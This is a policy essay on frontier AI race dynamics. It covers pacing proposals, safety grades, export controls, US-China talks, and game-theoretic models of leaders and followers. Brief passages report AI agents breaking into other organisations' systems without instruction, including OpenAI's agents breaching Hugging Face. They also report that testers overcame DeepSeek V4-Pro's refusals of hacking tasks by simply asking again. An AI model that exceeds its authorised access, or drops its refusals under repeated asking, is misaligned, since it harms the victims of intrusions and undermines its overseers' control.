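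Critics suspected self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Karpf allows that the concern may be genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader. If the other companies saw the proposal that way, one would expect them to have refused it, as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan.

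Most of them agreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, agreed and promised to admit independent evaluators too. He said his company had been discussing pacing for weeks. Musk agreed, although xAI was behind, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Alberto. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not agree. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay as evidence that companies could act on their own.

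Meta and xAI both trailed, but one rejected the proposal and the other endorsed it, so rank is a poor predictor of these replies. Endorsing the proposal was also easy. The only step that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take at once was to admit evaluators, which a leader and a follower could both do without slowing down.

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for AI legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Under a law, each American developer would know that its domestic rivals had to follow the same rules, which promises between companies cannot guarantee. As Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan*, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". An American law would still not bind developers in China.

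Amodei also claims that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If he is right, this is the closest thing to the restraint that Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the record is more mixed, and that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it and sometimes does not. By late November the company had released Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model on the Artificial Analysis index, so it had not stopped competing for the lead. Amodei had said that progress would seem fast even if companies slowed down.

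A company may be able to spread good practice without being far ahead. Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says other companies usually take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so, and calls this a "race to the top". It depends on attracting researchers. Success helps a company do that, but a large capability lead does not guarantee it. Zvi notes that a company could do this from second place, and objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

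### Are followers less careful?

Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute has published an AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade developers in areas such as risk assessment, safety research and plans for controlling very powerful systems. The table compares the December 2025 grades with Epoch AI's scores for leading models from about the same time, so it doesn't cover the pauses and promises of 2026.

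| Developer | Model and Epoch AI score | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, 154 | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, 152 | C+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 150 | C+ |
| xAI | Grok 4, 147 | D |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, 145 | D− |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2, 145 | D |

The three most capable developers have the three best grades, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.7. With six developers, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Within the leading group, the order is the reverse of what the restraint view would predict, since Google had the highest capability score and the lowest grade of the three. The table shows two clusters of developers that differ widely in safety practice. Meta and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, also received a D.

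Money explains part of the difference. Safety research and testing are expensive, and 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Meta and xAI could have afforded to do better than a D. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, and Epoch AI estimates, rather speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing power to train as OpenAI's GPT-5.

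Legal duties do not explain it either. American developers face roughly the same laws, yet their grades run from C+ to D. Companies respond differently even to the same voluntary rules. When the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Chinese state regulates what chatbots may say much more closely than American law does, so a comparison based on Western safety practices may miss some of what Chinese companies are required to do.

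Among the five American developers, rank is still associated with safety practice after allowing for resources and law, but five companies are too few to show that rank is the cause. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and would probably have run a careful company even if it had ranked third. A good safety record may also help a developer recruit researchers and win business customers, in which case safety would contribute to rank as well as result from it.

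The record of trailing developers offers some support for the view that followers gamble. xAI released Grok 4, which was near the top of the rankings, in July 2025 but did not publish a safety report until the next month. One might expect this from a follower close enough to win. Chinese developers, by contrast, release many of their best models as open weights, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* treats as a safety problem in itself. UK AISI explains that once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot monitor how people use it, ban dangerous users or take it back. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers usually got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

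A company that gives away its model mainly gains users rather than winning the race, so the release is not a gamble in Stafford and colleagues' sense. El Financiero describes an American start-up that switched to a Chinese model and cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000. The developer may be taking hardly any risk itself, because the people most likely to suffer from misuse are strangers. This gives it less reason to be careful than a follower who would share in the disaster.

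These models also show that a follower can do harm while trailing the leaders. Epoch AI reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly 1,000 dollars each. Its lag of six or seven months did give defenders with access to better models some time to prepare, which is how UK AISI thinks they should use the gap. A follower's model can also help defend against a leader's. Hugging Face used the Chinese GLM-5.2 to help defend itself and contain the damage when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

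### The American government

The American government has acted more to extend its lead in AI than to use that lead to slow down. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and in it President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan would speed up data centre construction, cut regulation and sell American AI to allies. It also supports research on controlling AI systems and asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test them for national security risks, but it includes no provision for slowing development if the tests go badly.

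David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, "so really, every month counts". A supporter of restraint could conclude from the same estimate that the country had half a year to devote to safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Qian thinks the answer in practice is always "further". When China falls behind on tests of capability, people worry about its electricity supply or its robots instead. Hobbes thought that people seek more power partly because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. A government that thinks this way will never consider its lead large enough to give up some of it for safety.

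Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days. At the end of September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither measure requires a company to slow down. The Next Web says an earlier voluntary framework, under which the White House reviews closed models for cyber risks, reportedly excludes open models.

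Washington has followed a mild form of the dominance view, trying to stay ahead by building more and by limiting China's access to advanced chips. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes how, after the success of Kimi K3, the administration issued new threats over the alleged theft of American technology, and El Financiero mentions a possible ban on Chinese models. In November the Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting American chips to Chinese companies abroad. All of this is meant to weaken a rival, but none of it resembles the attack on other countries' atomic projects that General Groves imagined in 1946. The United States had a lead of months in a technology whose military value was still uncertain, and its rival had nuclear weapons, so the risks of an attack would have far outweighed the likely gains.

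AI companies have encouraged the US government to stay ahead in AI. In a paper on the year 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in developing AI and should not waste their advantage in computing power. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited an analysis that estimated the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main chip designer, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also asks the industry to slow down, but the government has so far accepted only its argument for keeping the United States as far ahead as possible.

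### China and the dialogue

China's conduct has been closer to fast imitation than to despair or a desperate gamble. Its companies have kept investing, unlike the discouraged followers in the patent models, and they have good reason to stay close behind because following is cheap. Some have learned from American models and also appear to have obtained American chips illegally. Epoch AI's analysis of trade figures is consistent with more than 3 billion dollars' worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia. Smuggling somewhat resembles Hobbes's "secret machination", but it helps the weaker side catch up without directly damaging the stronger one. There is no public evidence that China has sabotaged an American data centre or training run, as Hendrycks and colleagues expected rivals to do if they feared a bid for dominance. China may not believe such a bid is close to succeeding, or successful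 sabotage may have stayed secret.

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the governance of AI. Amodei's wish to widen the American lead had given China reason to be suspicious, much as Baruch's plan had made Moscow suspicious.

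The United States and China agreed to talk about AI after Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government promised to limit its development of AI, so the agreement falls well short of the mutual restraint of an assurance game. Its most immediate use may be to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. That summer, American AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to. If the next target were Chinese, Beijing would need a way to find out whether the break-in was deliberate.

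## Whether widening or closing the gap lowers the danger

If a lead gives a country time to work on safety, its government should try to lengthen the lead. But if the main danger is a follower that believes it is losing, the leader might do better to share some of its technology, so that the follower has less reason to gamble. The United States has mostly tried to lengthen its lead, mainly by restricting exports of AI chips.

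### Keeping the follower behind

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a large model and more to run it, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The official purpose was to keep China from using them for weapons and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim a month earlier, saying that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead and had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, added controls of their own in 2023.

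The controls have changed often. Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing a chip for China, the H800, that stayed just within them. The Department of Commerce banned sales of the H800 in October 2023, but DeepSeek still used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, but not its newest chips, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The November 2026 rules on renting American chips abroad tightened the controls again.

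Export controls, like better security, slow the follower without speeding up the leader. Suppose controls halved a leading Chinese lab's computing power, and research speed was still proportional to the square root of computing power. The leading American lab would then do research about 2.6 times as fast as the Chinese lab, up from Parrack's estimate of 1.9, and could rebuild a lost month of its lead in under three weeks instead of about five.

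But controls work slowly, since China keeps the chips it already has. Amodei expects the controls to widen the lead over three to five years. If AI systems take over most AI research sooner, the lead at that point will depend largely on chips Nvidia has already sold.

### Will a distant follower give up?

Supporters of a long lead hope that it will discourage the follower as well as free the leader to slow down. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper by two of the three researchers who modelled the gambling follower, argues that whether a long lead discourages the follower depends on what the follower earns from ordinary AI along the way.

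In the model, one state leads another by some number of discoveries. In each period, a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Any new discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and, in every later period, benefits the winner and harms the loser. Until then, discoveries have ordinary uses. A state gets the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has, and half the benefit of one that both have.

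In one example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and research succeeds 40 per cent of the time but causes accidents that reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. Each period counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before. A follower with no hope of winning still gets 0.45 in every later period from each discovery it makes, which is worth 8.55 today. It therefore gains an average of 3.42 from each period of research and loses 1.25, so it never stops, however far behind it is. If a discovery were worth less than about 0.33 per period, a follower far enough behind would stop.

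AI today looks much more like the first case. Companies with the second-best model still earn money, and Chinese developers have kept going with far fewer chips than American ones. So the hope of discouraging the follower seems to be the weakest part of the argument for widening the gap.

### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose a pact instead. The follower stops its own research, and the leader gives it an older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing permanently.

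The follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also less frequent, because only the leader experiments, and it shares only what it has tested.

The leader keeps its word because the follower stays close enough to resume the race. Payments would not always hold the leader to its word. If the leader paid the follower to stay out, the gap would grow until the follower was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the money and race at once. Stafford and Trager find that when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, payments fail in this way but sharing still works.

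In the same example, where winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4, the pact works at only one size of gap.

| Gap in discoveries | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the pact | Shares | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would accept the pact | Refuses to share | Race |

A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. A leader three discoveries ahead is no longer worried enough to share. Handing over a discovery lowers its payoff by 8.55, because it has to split a benefit that it had to itself.

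With other numbers, the pact can hold over a wider range of gaps. Such a range exists if discoveries are frequent, each one is unlikely to be transformative, the ordinary benefits are moderate and the stakes of the race are high. High stakes, surprisingly, make a deal easier because they give the leader a reason to share. If the loser of the race loses 1 instead of 4, the leader has so little to fear that it will not share at any gap, even though the follower would always accept. If ordinary AI is too profitable, at least one side will reject the pact at every gap, which may be the situation now.

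The pact can survive some cheating. If the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing research, the follower may still find secret research too expensive, especially when transformative AI is distant or accidents are likely. If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over on fixed dates. But an unlucky leader may have nothing to hand over, and the follower cannot distinguish this from cheating. Stafford and Trager treat these two problems separately, but the United States and China would face both at once.

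One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected that this would make them permanently inferior. The superpowers then added a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that the technology stays civilian and helps countries use it safely. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

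The treaty shows that followers will sometimes accept an unequal settlement if they get enough in return. The Soviet Union did not think the Baruch Plan offered enough. It is less clear how much the technology mattered, because many of the countries that signed the treaty also had American or Soviet protection, and Stafford and Trager cite evidence that civilian nuclear help has made some countries more likely to seek a bomb. AI would be harder to divide into a part to share and a part to give up. Power stations and bombs are separate things, but the same AI model that writes software for a bank may also be able to help design its own successor.

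### A rule for everybody

Export controls and the pact both deal with a state that is clearly behind. The leading American companies are almost level, and for them the alternative to racing is a rule that slows them all equally. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference such a rule would make. Its model follows equal labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

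Slowing down gives safety research more time, so another month of delay usually reduces the total danger. Under a common rule, the labs accept the delay if the reduction is at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. When N labs race, each demands a reduction of at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the market prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is Nr instead of r because each lab bears only 1/N of the danger that its speed adds. The second term comes from the customers a lab can take from its rivals. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 per cent for each month, 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule.

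| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent in the first row from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on making models more capable, and chose κ to produce that split. The other rows follow from these assumptions, so they show how large the effect of a rule could be if the danger is this great. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the unlimited rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. That rule is close to a ban, because it leaves labs only 0.06 per cent of their computing power for capability research.

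If one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the unlimited rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

The three labs in Gan's model start level, but the formula for the prize can also be used to estimate the effect of a gap. If one lab had a year's head start, its gain from arriving a month earlier would be about 16 per cent smaller, and its rivals' gain about 6 per cent smaller. A lead would therefore slightly weaken the incentive to race.

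There is some evidence about what a leader will do alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its new frontier models by six weeks and said that no security incident had prompted the delay. This delay fits the restraint view better than the pauses that followed accidents do. It was also a fairly small sacrifice. With Gan's value of κ, arriving six weeks late would lower a lab's chance of winning a race among three equals from 33 to about 31 per cent.

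A common rule would have legal and political problems. Lawyers have warned that American courts might treat coordination among the big labs as an illegal restriction of output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Amodei has suggested an exemption from competition law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that the leading labs could use safety rules to protect their lead. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026 may raise the same antitrust problem, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord does not cover speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race.

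### Publishing everything

The gap would close most fully if every lab published all its findings immediately. In Gan's model, the labs then slow to the pace of the unlimited common rule without being forced to. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer wins customers from rivals. Each lab's research also moves all the others forward, so a lab that speeds up has to consider all of the added danger.

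In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greatest when teams are evenly matched, but in that case a team can still overtake its equal by cutting its precautions. Full publication removes the reason to race because it makes overtaking impossible.

In practice, publication would be much less effective. A lab that released its findings after six months would have a six-month head start, and one that kept some of its research secret would have a reason to hurry. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals. If American labs published everything, Chinese labs could read it, add their own unpublished work and try to win. The result is therefore a poor argument for American labs to publish alone, but a better one for a joint international project.

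### Fewer competitors

Governments could also change how many companies are racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

A simple example, which is not their model, shows why. Suppose firms share 30 units of resources equally. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the value of winning is proportional to what it spent on safety. Two firms would each spend 5 units on speed and 10 on safety. Three firms would each spend 4 on speed and 6 on safety. Going from two firms to three therefore raises total spending on speed from 10 to 12 and lowers the winner's spending on safety from 10 to 6.

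Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes a disaster more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Mergers, limits on resources, or a cautious public competitor can help in some conditions.

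A company can also leave the race on its own. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if the leader used the departing lab's chips and researchers to go faster.

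OpenAI still had the charter on its website in late June 2026, but Altman (2026) does not repeat its promise in *Our principles*, as Euronews (2026) noticed. He expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised competition for preventing a concentration of power. OpenAI does not seem to have formally withdrawn the promise, but it would be unwise to count on it, because OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was both closer to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, and competitors tend to think they are more careful than their rivals.

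### What decides the dispute

The case for widening the gap is strongest when the follower is far behind and not very hostile, because such a follower has little chance of winning by luck and would rather lose than risk a disaster. A hostile follower close behind is much harder to deal with, because pushing it further back may tempt it to gamble or to launch a preventive attack while it still can. Stafford and colleagues found that the shared risk can even fall if such a follower catches up. But parity is also dangerous when a small advantage decides the race.

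The follower's enmity depends partly on what it expects the leader to do with its lead. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, the follower gambled if its enmity was above about 0.77. Suppose the follower puts the harm of losing at 0.3 if the leader will use its lead for safety, and at 1 if the leader will use it to dominate. It will then gamble if it thinks the chance of domination is above about two in three. An export control accompanied by talk of unchallenged dominance could therefore make the follower more dangerous, while the same control might be fairly safe if the leader visibly slowed down.

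So far the American government has wanted to lead in AI without slowing down. A longer lead does little for safety if the leader does not use it to make AI safer, whatever Anthropic might do with its share of the lead. Widening the gap is therefore a worse policy than it looks in models where leaders use their leads for safety.

Export controls could still be useful in a bargain. Stafford and Trager count not restricting exports as a way of sharing technology, so the United States could offer China chips in return for verifiable limits on its most dangerous research. In the H200 deal of 2025, the United States offered China better chips and asked for a quarter of the revenue, but did not ask for any restraint.
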